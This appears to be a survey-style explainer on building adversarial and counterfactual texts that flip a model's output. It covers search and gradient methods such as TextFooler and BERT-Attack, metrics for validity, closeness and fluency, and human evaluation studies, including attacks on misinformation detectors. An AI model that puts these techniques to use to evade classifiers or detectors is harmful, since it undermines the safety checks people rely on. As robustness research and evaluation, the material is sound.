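# Search, gradient guidance and sampling for adversarial and counterfactual text: success, fluency and closeness to the original

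## Changing a text so that a model's output changes

An adversarial or counterfactual text is an edited version of an original text that makes a machine-learning model give a different output. This model, called the target model, may be a classifier that labels texts or a language model that predicts the next word. Researchers build such texts to expose a model's mistakes, explain its decisions and produce extra training data. They usually want an edit to change the output as intended (validity), read like text a person might have written (fluency) and leave most of the original unchanged (minimality).

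A sentiment classifier, which labels film reviews as positive or negative, makes the difficulty easy to see. Take an invented review of twelve words that such a classifier labels negative:

> The film is slow and most of the jokes simply fell flat

Suppose the aim is a positive label. Here are three attempts, with the results one might expect:

- "The film is slow and most of the jokes superb fell delightful." Two strongly positive words tip the classifier, but nobody would write this.
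- "I have rarely laughed so much at the cinema, and I would happily go again." The label changes and the English is fine. Hardly anything of the original survives, though, so the edit reveals little about which words had mattered.
- "The film is slow and some of the jokes simply fell flat." One word has changed, the sentence is natural, and the label is still negative.

Something like "The film is brisk and most of the jokes simply hit home" would do, at a cost of three words.

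Real systems fail in all of these ways. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial text, gives an example in which a classifier labels a news item about an email scam as science and technology with 97 percent confidence. After an attack changes the police force's "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", the classifier labels the item as world news with 54 percent confidence. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of wholesale rewriting, in which one system turned a review calling a film one of the worst ever into a cheerful passage about screen tests and film history. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) tested a method that gives a language model a single chance to edit a news article minimally. One model's edits stayed close to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.86 out of 1, but changed the classifier's label only 16 percent of the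 time.

### The problem in symbols

Write *x* for the original text, *f* for the target model and *y′* for the output that the edit should produce. The task is to find a text *x′* that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y', \quad x' \text{ plausible as text.}$$

Here *d* is a distance, such as the number of changed words or the difference in meaning. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) define the problem this way in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* and also require fluency. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, require only that *f(x′)* differ from *f(x)*. The two conditions are equivalent when there are only two labels, but with four news topics the second is easier to meet, because any of the other three topics will do.

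A hard condition gives a search little to work with. A candidate either flips the label or doesn't, and one that almost flips it earns no credit. Many methods therefore turn the conditions into penalties and minimise a single sum:

$$L(x') = \ell(f(x'), y') + \lambda_{\text{flu}}\, C(x') + \lambda_{\text{dist}}\, d(x, x').$$

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) uses a sum of this kind. The loss ℓ measures how far the target model is from the wanted output. In this paper it is a margin loss. If the classifier's raw score is 2 for "negative" and 0.5 for "positive", and the required lead is 1, then the loss is 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, and it reaches zero once "positive" leads by 1. *C* is the cross-entropy of the text, a language model's average surprise per token, which is a rough proxy for poor fluency. The two weights λ set how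 much fluency and closeness to the original count relative to the loss. If the fluency weight is zero, the "superb fell delightful" edit is a good solution, and *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) attributes the nonsensical output of one well-known gradient method to the lack of a fluency incentive. If the distance weight is very high, the best solution is to leave the review unchanged. Minimizing the sum doesn't guarantee a flipped label, so each candidate has to be checked with the target model.

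### Adversarial texts, counterfactuals and feature activation

People run this search for different reasons, and the reason decides what counts as a good result.

An adversarial text should make the model err. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) also requires that human readers give the edited text the same label as before, that its meaning stay similar and that it read naturally. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a review that calls "Enigma" a good name for a film "this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Replacing "good" with "terrific" flips the classifier's label, although the review is still clearly negative.

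A counterfactual text can change the meaning of the original. The same researchers point out that changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" should change the label. When it does, the model has made no mistake, and the edit is useful because it shows which word the decision depended on.

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are different kinds of object. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that they are formally equivalent, since both are the nearest input that the network puts in another class. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that an adversarial example has to be misclassified. A classifier that is never wrong would therefore have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, because one could still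 find the nearest input with a different label. A smaller difference, Freiesleben adds, is that an attacker can use an edit that is merely close, whereas an explanation needs the closest one. For example, if a rejected loan applicant sees an accepted application with a higher salary and a different gender, gender will look like a cause even if the salary alone would have been enough.

The thought experiment seems to settle the definitions, but it changes little for the algorithms, because the true label doesn't appear in the formula above. A search that minimises the sum may return either sort of text. Telling which takes a human reader, or a constraint that stands in for one, such as allowing only near-synonyms as replacements. Usage also varies. Under Freiesleben's definition a counterfactual can have any true label, while under the one in the survey by Wang, Qiu and colleagues it should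 ideally change the human's verdict as well as the model's.

A third use looks inside the model. As a language model processes a text it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and some directions in them respond to a recognisable concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to pick out such directions, which researchers call SAE latents. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, look for the text that drives one latent *i* as high as possible:

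$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} f_i(x),$$

where *f_i(x)* is now the strength of that latent on text *x*. The point is to learn what the latent responds to. The usual alternative is to run the model over a large corpus and collect the passages with the highest activations, but if two properties always occur together in the corpus (a topic and a language, say), the passages can't show which of them the latent tracks. A text built for the purpose may separate them.

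This version has no original text, so the distance term drops out. It can return when a method edits an existing text. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) sets tasks in which a method may rewrite only one sentence of a story to change the word that a model predicts at the end. In one story, Max sets off on a mountain trail, having "checked the weather forecast and packed extra water", and will arrive at the summit either triumphant or injured. To favour "injured", a search algorithm rewrote the sentence as "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear."

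The same algorithms serve all these purposes because they only need a number to raise or lower. Whether that number is a label's score, a next word's score or a latent's activation, the procedure for proposing and comparing edits stays the same. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) adds a fluency term to an algorithm from the adversarial literature and applies it to single neurons, output scores and arbitrary directions in activation space. Algorithms designed for adversarial prompts don't suit latents perfectly, however. Cardoso and colleagues note that hours of computing may be worthwhile for one adversarial prompt that works in many contexts, whereas each latent needs its own quick run.

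### Tokens, embeddings and gradients

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000 entries. The model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers, most simply by looking it up in a table with one row per token.

Gradient methods depend on a second way of describing the lookup. Each token becomes a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. In a toy vocabulary of "film", "slow", "brisk" and "flat", the word "slow" is (0, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the table's second row, just as the lookup would. Unlike the lookup, the multiplication has a derivative with respect to its input.

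The gradient gives such a derivative for each input number, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that number changes slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust a network's weights, but a text search keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to guide changes to the input. A single backward pass gives a rate for every vocabulary entry at every position, including the rate for adding a little "brisk" where "slow" now stands. Ebrahimi and colleagues used these rates to rank possible swaps without trying each one. The ranking is an estimate because the rates describe slight changes, while a swap takes one entry from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 0.

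Computing a gradient requires access to the target model's weights, known as white-box access. With black-box access, researchers see only the model's outputs, which may include confidence scores or just the label.

Most language models write by autoregressive sampling. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far, draws one, appends it and repeats. After "most of the jokes simply fell", the token "flat" might get a probability of 0.6 and "home" almost none. The text tends to be fluent because the model rarely draws tokens that fit badly. The same probabilities can score a text that somebody else wrote, and the average of their negative logarithms is the cross-entropy *C* in the sum above. Autoregressive sampling is awkward for editing because the model draws each token without using the text to its right. For example, a word that continues "the jokes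 simply" well may clash with the "flat" that follows.

### Why text is harder than images

Researchers first studied adversarial examples mostly in images, where gradients work well. An image with a slightly brighter pixel is still an image, so one can take a small step in the direction the gradient indicates, compute a new gradient and step again.

Text is made of discrete tokens, so a method can't change it in arbitrarily small steps. A network can process the point halfway between the embeddings of "slow" and "brisk", but no token has that embedding, so no one can type it. A method must either swap one token for another directly or work with such blends for a while and convert them back to real words at the end.

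Distance is also hard to measure in text. In images, people usually can't see a small numerical change, but Guo and colleagues point out that inserting "not" into a sentence is a single edit that can negate the whole sentence. A paraphrase, meanwhile, may replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. A method may therefore do well when closeness is measured by counting edits and badly when it is measured by comparing meanings, or the reverse.

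Another difficulty is the number of candidates. If each of the twelve words in the film review is one token and the vocabulary has 50,000 entries, there are 12 × 50,000, or about 600,000, ways to swap a single token. A fast classifier that handles a thousand texts a second would check them all in ten minutes. Two swaps at once allow about 165 billion combinations, which would take the same classifier five years. Three swaps, the number needed for "brisk … hit home", would take close to 900,000 years. There are 50,000¹², or roughly 2 × 10⁵⁶, possible texts of twelve tokens, and inserting or deleting words adds texts of other lengths.

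Swapping one word at a time would avoid the combinatorial explosion if every swap improved the text, but often some don't. To get from "fell flat" to "hit home" by single swaps, a search has to pass through "hit flat" or "fell home", and a fluency penalty is likely to rule out both. The search may then stop at a local optimum, a text that no single permitted edit improves although a better text exists. Graham and colleagues describe single-token search as prone to this problem and argue that escaping it may require changing several tokens together.

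The space is also usually too large for anyone to know how good the best answer would have been. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving models short descriptions of houses, patients or workers built from two to four features. Each dataset had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so they could query the model on every one and find the closest input that changed its answer. No such check exists for ordinary prose. Kalyvas and colleagues, who work with film reviews among other texts, warn that the edits they call minimal stay close to the original but are not necessarily the closest possible.

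### Four views on how to search

No method can test every candidate text, so each needs a way to choose which ones to test. Researchers have taken four main approaches.

Some researchers search without gradients. They treat the target model as a black box, draw candidates from a restricted list, such as the fifty nearest synonyms that Jin and colleagues allow for each word, and keep those that move the output in the desired direction. Others follow the target model's gradients, which they consider the best guide to which of the 600,000 swaps are worth trying. A third group has a language model write the edit, reasoning that this makes the text fluent with little extra effort, and uses the target model to check the result and perhaps send it back for another attempt. A fourth group argues for combining gradients and language models, for instance by alternating between gradient-guided swaps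 and language-model rewrites, because gradients are good at finding what affects the target model and language models are good at making it readable.

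## How success, fluency and closeness are measured

Researchers compare methods by measuring validity, minimality and fluency. Each criterion has several measures, which can give conflicting results or differ from readers' judgments.

### Whether the edit works

The usual measure of validity is the flip rate, the share of edits that change the target model's label. Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2024), in *CEval*, a benchmark for counterfactual text, define it over *N* texts as

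$$\text{FR} = \frac{\text{number of texts whose label changes}}{N}.$$

They add the probability change, which records how far the edits move the model towards the wanted label:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(P(y'_i \mid x'_i) - P(y'_i \mid x_i)\big).$$

Suppose a method edits four negative reviews to make them positive, and the classifier answers "positive" once the probability passes 0.5.

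| Review | P(positive) before | P(positive) after | Change | Label flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.46 | no |
| B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 | yes |
| C | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.85 | yes |
| D | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 | no |

The flip rate is 2/4 = 0.5 and the average probability change is 1.44/4 = 0.36. Review A's probability changes more than four times as much as review B's, but of the two, only B counts as a success.

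Real results also show a gap between flip rate and probability change. In CEval, two methods each flipped 39 percent of the labels on sentence pairs that a classifier labels as entailment, contradiction or neutral, but their probability changes were 0.33 and 0.10. Nguyen and colleagues read a high flip rate with a low probability change as a sign that the edits end up near the decision boundary. With three labels, another possible reason is that some edits flip the label to one other than the target.

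An edit can reverse the sentiment of a text without changing the classifier's label. When people rewrote film reviews to reverse the sentiment, the classifier in CEval changed its label for only 81 percent of the experts' rewrites and 85 percent of the crowdworkers'. Most of the shortfall is probably classifier error, so a flip rate of 100 percent can mean that a method exploits classifier mistakes that a human writer would not think of.

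Other targets need different measures of success. For SAE latents, Graham and colleagues divide the activation by the highest one in a set of corpus examples, so a score of 2 means the activation is twice that of the strongest natural example. For their story tasks, they take the difference between the model's raw scores for the wanted word and the original word. Both measures can rise for uninteresting reasons, which people will notice only if they read the outputs. In a sample of 20 stories, a gradient-guided search had put the wanted word into the editable sentence in 8 cases. In another story, the model was supposed to call a politician's healthcare plan "rash" rather than "sound". The search produced a garbled line about shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more likely, but in the sense of a skin condition.

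### How close the edit stays to the original

The most common distance measure is the token-level Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. If each word is a token, changing "The film is slow and most of the jokes simply fell flat" to "The film is brisk and most of the jokes simply hit home" takes three substitutions, so the distance is 3.

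Three changes matter less in a page than in a sentence. Kalyvas and colleagues therefore divide by the length of the longer text and subtract from 1:

$$\text{closeness}(x, x') = 1 - \frac{d(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)}.$$

For the film review this gives 1 − 3/12 = 0.75, and an unchanged text scores 1.

Neither version takes account of meaning: an inserted "not" still counts as a single edit. Embedding similarity is an attempt to measure meaning directly. A separate network, the sentence encoder, turns each text into one vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

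$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The cosine similarity of the toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. High values are easy to get. When Kalyvas and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to edit film reviews so that the model's own classification of them would change, 82 percent of the edits succeeded, and the average similarity to the originals was 0.97. An edit can thus reverse a review's judgement of the film and leave the text almost identical by this measure, presumably because the plot summary and other content don't change.

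The similarity thresholds that attacks use are often too low to ensure that meaning is preserved. TextFooler, the synonym attack by Jin and colleagues, accepts replacement words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity to the original as low as 0.5. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) asked people which substitutions kept the meaning, and used their answers to set minimums of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole sentences. Other encoders would need their own thresholds.

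None of these distances shows whether a smaller edit would have worked. Excess distance does, by subtracting the distance of the nearest edit that flips the label, *x*\*:

$$\text{ED} = d(x, x') - d(x, x^{*}).$$

If the nearest successful edit is at a distance of 0.05 and a method's edit is at 0.28, the excess is 0.23. The excess can be computed only when *x*\* is known, which limits it to small, fully searchable sets of inputs such as those of Mayne and colleagues.

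Average distances can also mislead, because many papers compute them over successful edits only. Suppose one method flips 20 easy reviews out of 100 by changing two words in each. A second method does the same on those 20 and flips the other 80 by changing eight words in each. The averages are 2 words and (20 × 2 + 80 × 8)/100 = 6.8 words, so the first method scores more than three times better even though it fails on 80 reviews. For example, Mayne and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3, when asked for minimal edits, had an average excess distance of only 0.01 to 0.02. But they average over valid edits, and only about 40 percent of o3's edits were valid. They also report exact match, which counts failures because it is the share of all inputs for which a model finds a nearest successful edit.

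### Whether the edit touches the relevant words

An edit can flip the label and stay close to the original while changing words that have little to do with the judgement. Kalyvas and colleagues therefore introduced evidence-supported modification precision (ESMP). It relies on datasets in which people have marked the words that justify each label. An alignment of the two texts lists the individual edits, and every edit inside a marked passage counts as a true positive (TP) and every other edit as a false positive (FP):

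$$\text{ESMP} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}.$$

If annotators marked "slow" and "fell flat" in the film review, a method that changes those three words and also turns "jokes" into "gags" has a precision of 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Kalyvas and colleagues chose precision because recall, the share of marked words that the method changed, would reward larger edits.

Averaged over three ways of prompting, the largest Llama and Qwen models scored 0.50 and 0.59 on film reviews, so over 40 percent of each model's edits fell outside the marked evidence. The smallest Llama model scored 0.33, with edits that almost never flipped its label. That score may be no better than chance, because random edits would score about 0.33 if annotators marked a third of a review.

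ESMP measures agreement with people, which is different from finding what the target model relies on. If a classifier has learned to treat a director's name as a sign of a negative review, the most revealing edit changes that name, but its ESMP is zero. The two goals also diverged in the experiments. Under one prompt, the model had to list the words behind its decision and then change only those. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised ESMP on film reviews from 0.43 to 0.60 but lowered the flip rate from 92 to 82 percent. Across all models, the prompt often gave the highest ESMP but did not consistently increase flips. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that it can make explanations look more human without making them more faithful to the model.

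### Fluency by perplexity

For fluency, most papers let a language model score the text. With tokens *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, cross-entropy and perplexity are

$$C = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(z_i \mid z_1, \dots, z_{i-1}), \qquad \text{PPL} = e^{C}.$$

If the model gives four successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, then *C* is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.30 + 4.61)/4 = 2.25 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and the perplexity is about 9.5. This is about the same uncertainty as in an even choice among nine or ten tokens.

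The normal value depends on the length of the text. Thompson and colleagues report that 12-token slices of the Pile, a large corpus of mostly English text, average 3.7 nats with a standard deviation of 1.1. One standard deviation above the mean is 4.8 nats, or a perplexity of about 121. That would be very bad for a long article, but it is normal for a short slice, where the model has few preceding words to predict from. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) also found that short texts tend to score worse, and that punctuation marks alone can change the value a good deal.

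Length also affects how much one bad word raises perplexity. Replacing a word with one a thousand times less likely adds 6.9 nats to the text's total negative log-likelihood. Ignoring the effect on later words, this raises the perplexity of a 12-token text by 78 percent and that of a 200-token review by 3.5 percent, though a reader would stumble over the word in either.

A very low perplexity can mean that text is repetitive, because repetition is easy to predict. If a model gives each copy of a repeated word a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.1, which is lower than that of real prose. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) measured the perplexity of text from models with altered activations, found that it didn't match ratings of coherence, and suggested repetition as the reason.

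In ContextBench, Graham and colleagues accept only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 nats (a perplexity of roughly 20 to 8,100), a range they took from human-written text. The upper limit is generous. One of Thompson and colleagues' search results, "weaving Chloe Glor's code. It's data; everything an", has a perplexity of 1,059, or 7.0 nats, under their scoring model. It would pass if the ContextBench scoring model gave it the same score. Graham and colleagues list this dependence on the scoring model among the faults of cross-entropy.

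Two studies disagree on how well language-model scores match human ratings. Graham and colleagues asked five people to rate 80 edited story sentences, 20 from each of four methods, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy, which means that people and the model put the sentences in nearly the same order. Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025), in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, collected 1,500 ratings from native English speakers on edited sentences from the US central bank's communications, and found a correlation of only −0.06 between fluency and perplexity. The method with the lowest average perplexity, 37, received the worst ratings, and the one with the highest, 101, received the best. Neither dividing each perplexity by that of the original sentence nor switching to another scoring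 model improved the match.

The two results are probably compatible. The ratings in ContextBench covered the whole scale, and cross-entropy is good at separating gibberish from prose. The three financial methods had average ratings between 2.9 and 3.4 out of 5, and passable sentences are harder to rank. Perplexity also doesn't capture some of their faults. Central-bank staff, who rated a few of the sentences, complained of misused technical terms and of sentences that broke off, but missing words don't raise a sentence's perplexity. Edit distance predicted the ratings better than perplexity did (−0.21 for the lay readers and −0.56 for the bank staff), perhaps because the original sentences were fluent and a small edit was unlikely to spoil them.

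### Fluency and meaning by language-model judges

The other automatic method is to have a language model rate the text. Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 grade grammar, cohesiveness and fluency from 1 to 5. On film reviews, it gave Llama-2's edits an average of 3.14, experts' edits 2.96 and crowdworkers' edits 2.93. Llama-2's edits also scored best with Mistral-7B as the rater and on perplexity under GPT-2. Language models may favour text by other language models, or Llama-2 may have written more fluently than the experts and crowdworkers. There were no human ratings of the same texts, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

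Absolute scores from different judges aren't comparable. For grammar, GPT-3.5 gave the experts' texts 2.90 and Mistral gave them 4.81. The two judges ranked the methods almost identically, but their scores for individual texts correlated moderately to strongly, at 0.4 to 0.7.

Model judges have done better at deciding whether an edit keeps the meaning. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared a Gemini model's judgments with those of two people on 150 examples, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.68 between the model and one person, 0.64 between the model and the other, and 0.63 between the two people. The model was therefore about as reliable as a second human reader, though neither was very reliable.

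### What people find when they check

Morris and colleagues asked people to judge two attacks that swap words for synonyms: TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which evolves a population of candidates. Such attacks are meant to preserve meaning, and their papers often report that they do. People rated whether the changes preserved the original text's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The question avoided the word "similar" because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, regardless of what those words mean. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both well below the 4 that stands for "agree". One edit turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker detected new errors in 38 percent of the edits. When people saw real and altered sentences from film reviews, shuffled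 together, they told them apart 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then reran TextFooler with the stricter similarity thresholds and the grammar checker built into the search. People now agreed, on average, that the edits preserved the meaning, but the success rate on short film reviews fell from 87 to 11 percent. The rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on every dataset, so most of the original success had evidently come from edits that violated the attack's constraints.

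*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the largest human study. Its 378 participants read texts drawn from a pool of more than 3,000, which included originals and the output of nine word-substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers. Each participant saw five originals and five altered texts, one at a time. For each text, they labelled the sentiment, rated how clear the meaning was, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later, they tried to pick out the altered words and compared a text with its original.

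Participants gave 28 percent of the adversarial texts a different label from the one in the dataset. They also mislabelled 11 percent of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 points. Participants correctly labelled over 84 percent of the texts from four attacks but only 55 percent from two others, little better than chance. They suspected computer involvement in 60 percent of the adversarial texts and 21 percent of the originals. When they knew how many words had changed, they found 52 percent of the changed words.

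Two of the findings concern the automatic measures. The number of changed words did not affect whether people gave a text its original label, although texts with more changes seemed more suspicious and less clear. A low edit distance therefore does not guarantee that a word-substitution attack has preserved the sentiment. People reported new grammar errors in 41 percent of the adversarial texts, while the grammar checker that Morris and colleagues had also used found errors in 18 percent.

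In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers also tended to disagree that the substituted words kept the meaning. This was true for every attack, whether or not they saw the surrounding sentence. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang (2022) found that four common ways of choosing replacements produce many that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. One cause is that a thesaurus lists synonyms for every sense of a word, including senses the sentence doesn't use.

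The worst results come from attacks on misinformation detectors. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), an entry in a research competition, reports that human assessors judged only 11 percent of its adversarial examples to have kept their meaning. The automatic score was much higher, partly because a text of several sentences can lose the meaning of one and still resemble the original overall. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that 7 percent of the examples from another attack kept their meaning, 63 percent changed it and 30 percent were nonsense. That sample was unusually hard, since nearly all of it targeted a classifier trained to resist attacks. The paper attributes the poor results to the language model that proposed the replacement words, because a word that fits the context can mean the opposite of the original.

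These studies cover attacks that replace or delete words, mostly from before 2022, and provide little evidence about text rewritten by recent language models. The finding about labels matters less for counterfactuals, which may change the meaning, but unnatural wording is a fault in both adversarial and counterfactual text.

### What a fair comparison must report

All three criteria have to be measured on the same inputs, because improving one often worsens another. In an example from the instructions to the linguists who judged edits for *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), replacing "destroy" with "save" sounds more natural than replacing it with "knock", but reverses the meaning. To compare quality, *Q-FAKER* (2025) used only the 166 texts on which all three of its methods had succeeded, hid the methods' names from the judging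 model and shuffled the order. Using the same texts avoids the distortion that comes from averaging each method's quality over different successes. However, the shared successes are likely to be the easy texts, so the comparison also needs each method's flip rate on the full set.

The rules for an acceptable edit should be the same for every method. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because its rules allowed worse edits, not because its search was better. When Morris and colleagues tested both searches on short film reviews under TextFooler's loose rules, GeneticAttack succeeded on 95 percent and TextFooler on 91 percent. Under strict rules, the rates were 12 percent for GeneticAttack and 11 percent for TextFooler.

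Evaluations should also report each method's access to the target model. In CEval, two of the methods could use the classifier while editing, whereas Llama-2 and the human writers had only the text and an instruction. Differences in flip rate between these groups reflect this advantage as well as the quality of the editing.

Almost any method improves with more attempts. If each attempt has an independent 40 percent chance of flipping the label, the best of five succeeds 92 percent of the time. Dobiczek and colleagues kept the best of five attempts for every method. *LBA* (2026) compares attacks under a small fixed budget of queries to the target model, and quality suffers, with GPT-4o rating only 28 to 38 percent of the resulting film reviews as fluent. Without such a budget, GeneticAttack scored one point higher than TextFooler under the strict rules, but used 4,432 queries per text against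 TextFooler's 27. Comparing a gradient-based search with a black-box one requires measuring computing time as well as queries, because each gradient step needs a backward pass through the model. This took Graham and colleagues about a second on one graphics card for eight candidates at once, and a run of 150 steps took over two and a half minutes.

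## The case for searching without gradients

Text consists of discrete tokens, so the most direct way to find a useful edit is trial and error. A search without gradients swaps some words, scores the new text with the target model and keeps the swaps that help. It needs only black-box access, so it works even on commercial models with private weights. Every candidate is real text, so the search never has to convert blends of embeddings back into words.

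A search can also apply absolute rules. For example, a filter can discard every candidate that changes a name or more than three words, however large its gain on the target model. A penalty in a weighted sum doesn't guarantee that such edits are rejected, because a large enough gain can outweigh it.

### The recipe on a six-word review

Most of these searches rank the words, propose replacements, filter them and then choose from those left. For example, a sentiment classifier labels the invented review "A dull film with wooden acting" negative with a probability of 0.96, and the aim is to change the label to positive.

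**Rank.** The search deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the original label *y* falls:

$$I(w_i) = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x \text{ without } w_i).$$

| Deleted word | P(negative) | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| dull | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| film | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| with | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| wooden | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| acting | 0.93 | 0.03 |

This takes seven queries, one for the original and six for the deletions.

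A search without gradients can propose replacements for a word and then filter them. For "dull", a synonym list might include "boring", "drab", "muted", "blunt" and "dullness". A part-of-speech check removes "dullness" because it is a noun, and a check with a sentence encoder removes "blunt" because it changes the sentence's meaning too much. Neither check requires querying the target model.

The search tries the remaining words and gets 0.97 for "boring", 0.90 for "drab" and 0.62 for "muted". None flips the label, so it keeps "muted", which scored lowest, and moves on to "wooden". With "muted" in place, "stiff" gives 0.58, "restrained" 0.46 and "oaken" 0.41. The last two flip the label, and a common rule is to take the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original. If that is "restrained", the result is "A muted film with restrained acting", after 7 + 3 + 3 = 13 queries. This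 reads well, but a person might take it for mild praise, which would make it a counterfactual rather than an adversarial example.

Trying every combination of replacements would take far more work. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) counts the possible altered texts as (*T* + 1)^*W* − 1 for *W* words with *T* replacements each. Three replacements for each of six words give 4⁶ − 1 = 4,095 texts, and fifty for each of twenty words give more than 10³⁴.

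The example fixed the order of the words in advance and never reconsidered a swap. Plain greedy search tries every replacement at every position before each swap, which here takes 18 queries for the first swap and 15 for the second. Beam search does the same but keeps the *b* best texts instead of one. It can therefore keep an edit that looks poor at first, such as "hit flat" on the way from "fell flat" to "hit home", if the edit passes the filters. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of *p* texts for *g* rounds, changes a word in each and recombines the more successful ones. Particle swarm search also keeps a population, but moves each text towards its own best earlier version and the best text in the group.

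Yoo and colleagues ran these searches with the same replacement words and filters. The target was BERT, a 2018 language model trained to fill in hidden words, which researchers often retrain as a classifier. The table gives the success rate and the average number of queries per success.

| Search | Queries grow with | Film reviews, about 20 words | Yelp reviews, about 150 words |
|---|---|---|---|
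| Greedy with word ranking | *W·T* | 17.8%, 28 queries | 33.2%, 187 queries |
| Greedy | *W²·T* | 20.6%, 35 | 39.5%, 810 |
| Beam, *b* = 8 | *b·W²·T* | 21.8%, 175 | 42.7%, 5,546 |
| Genetic | *g·p·T* | 21.8%, 516 | 37.6%, 5,098 |
| Particle swarm | *g·p·W·T* | 21.8%, 2,413 | 47.2%, 20,279 |

On the short reviews, beam search uses almost ninety times as many queries as the ranked search and raises the success rate by four percentage points. On the Yelp reviews, the gain is larger and the edits are also better. Where every search succeeded, beam search changed 3.2 percent of the words and raised perplexity by 20 percent, while the ranked search changed 6.5 percent and raised perplexity by 44 percent.

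Plain greedy search consistently performs almost as well as beam search. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the problem may be approximately submodular, which means that each swap helps less as the text accumulates more of them. On such problems, a greedy choice can't do much worse than the best one. The phrase "hit home" is an exception, since neither word helps much without the other.

The benchmark also compared ranking words by the size of the gradient with ranking them by the effect of deleting or masking each one. Deleting or masking did at least as well in 12 of 15 comparisons. Access to the weights therefore saved queries but otherwise helped little in choosing which words to edit.

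### TextFooler and BERT-Attack

TextFooler, the 2019 attack by Jin and colleagues, ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as in the example. For each word, it takes the 50 nearest neighbours in an embedding space built to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The paper gives the minimum similarity for these neighbours as 0.7, although Morris and colleagues give it as 0.5. TextFooler then drops candidates that have a different part of speech or make the whole sentence too different from the original.

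TextFooler's sentence filter affects quality more than success. In "like a south of the border melrose place", TextFooler changed "place" to "spot" with the filter and to "mise" without it. On short film reviews, removing the filter lowered the classifier's accuracy under attack from 11.5 to 6.2 percent and the average similarity to the original from 0.65 to 0.58.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) replaced the synonym list with BERT. The method masks each word in turn to rank it, then runs the whole unmasked sentence through BERT once and takes the most probable words at each position as candidates. Leaving the original word in place keeps the suggestions closer to its meaning. If BERT were given only "I like the" and a gap, "dog" would fit as well as "cat".

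On film reviews averaging 215 words, TextFooler reduced a classifier's accuracy from 90.9 to 13.6 percent, and BERT-Attack reduced it to 11.4 percent. BERT-Attack also changed fewer words than TextFooler (4.4 percent against 6.1) and needed fewer queries (454 against 1,134). Gradient methods can reduce accuracy further. Guo and colleagues' method left a news classifier with 2.5 percent accuracy, compared with 10.6 percent for BERT-Attack.

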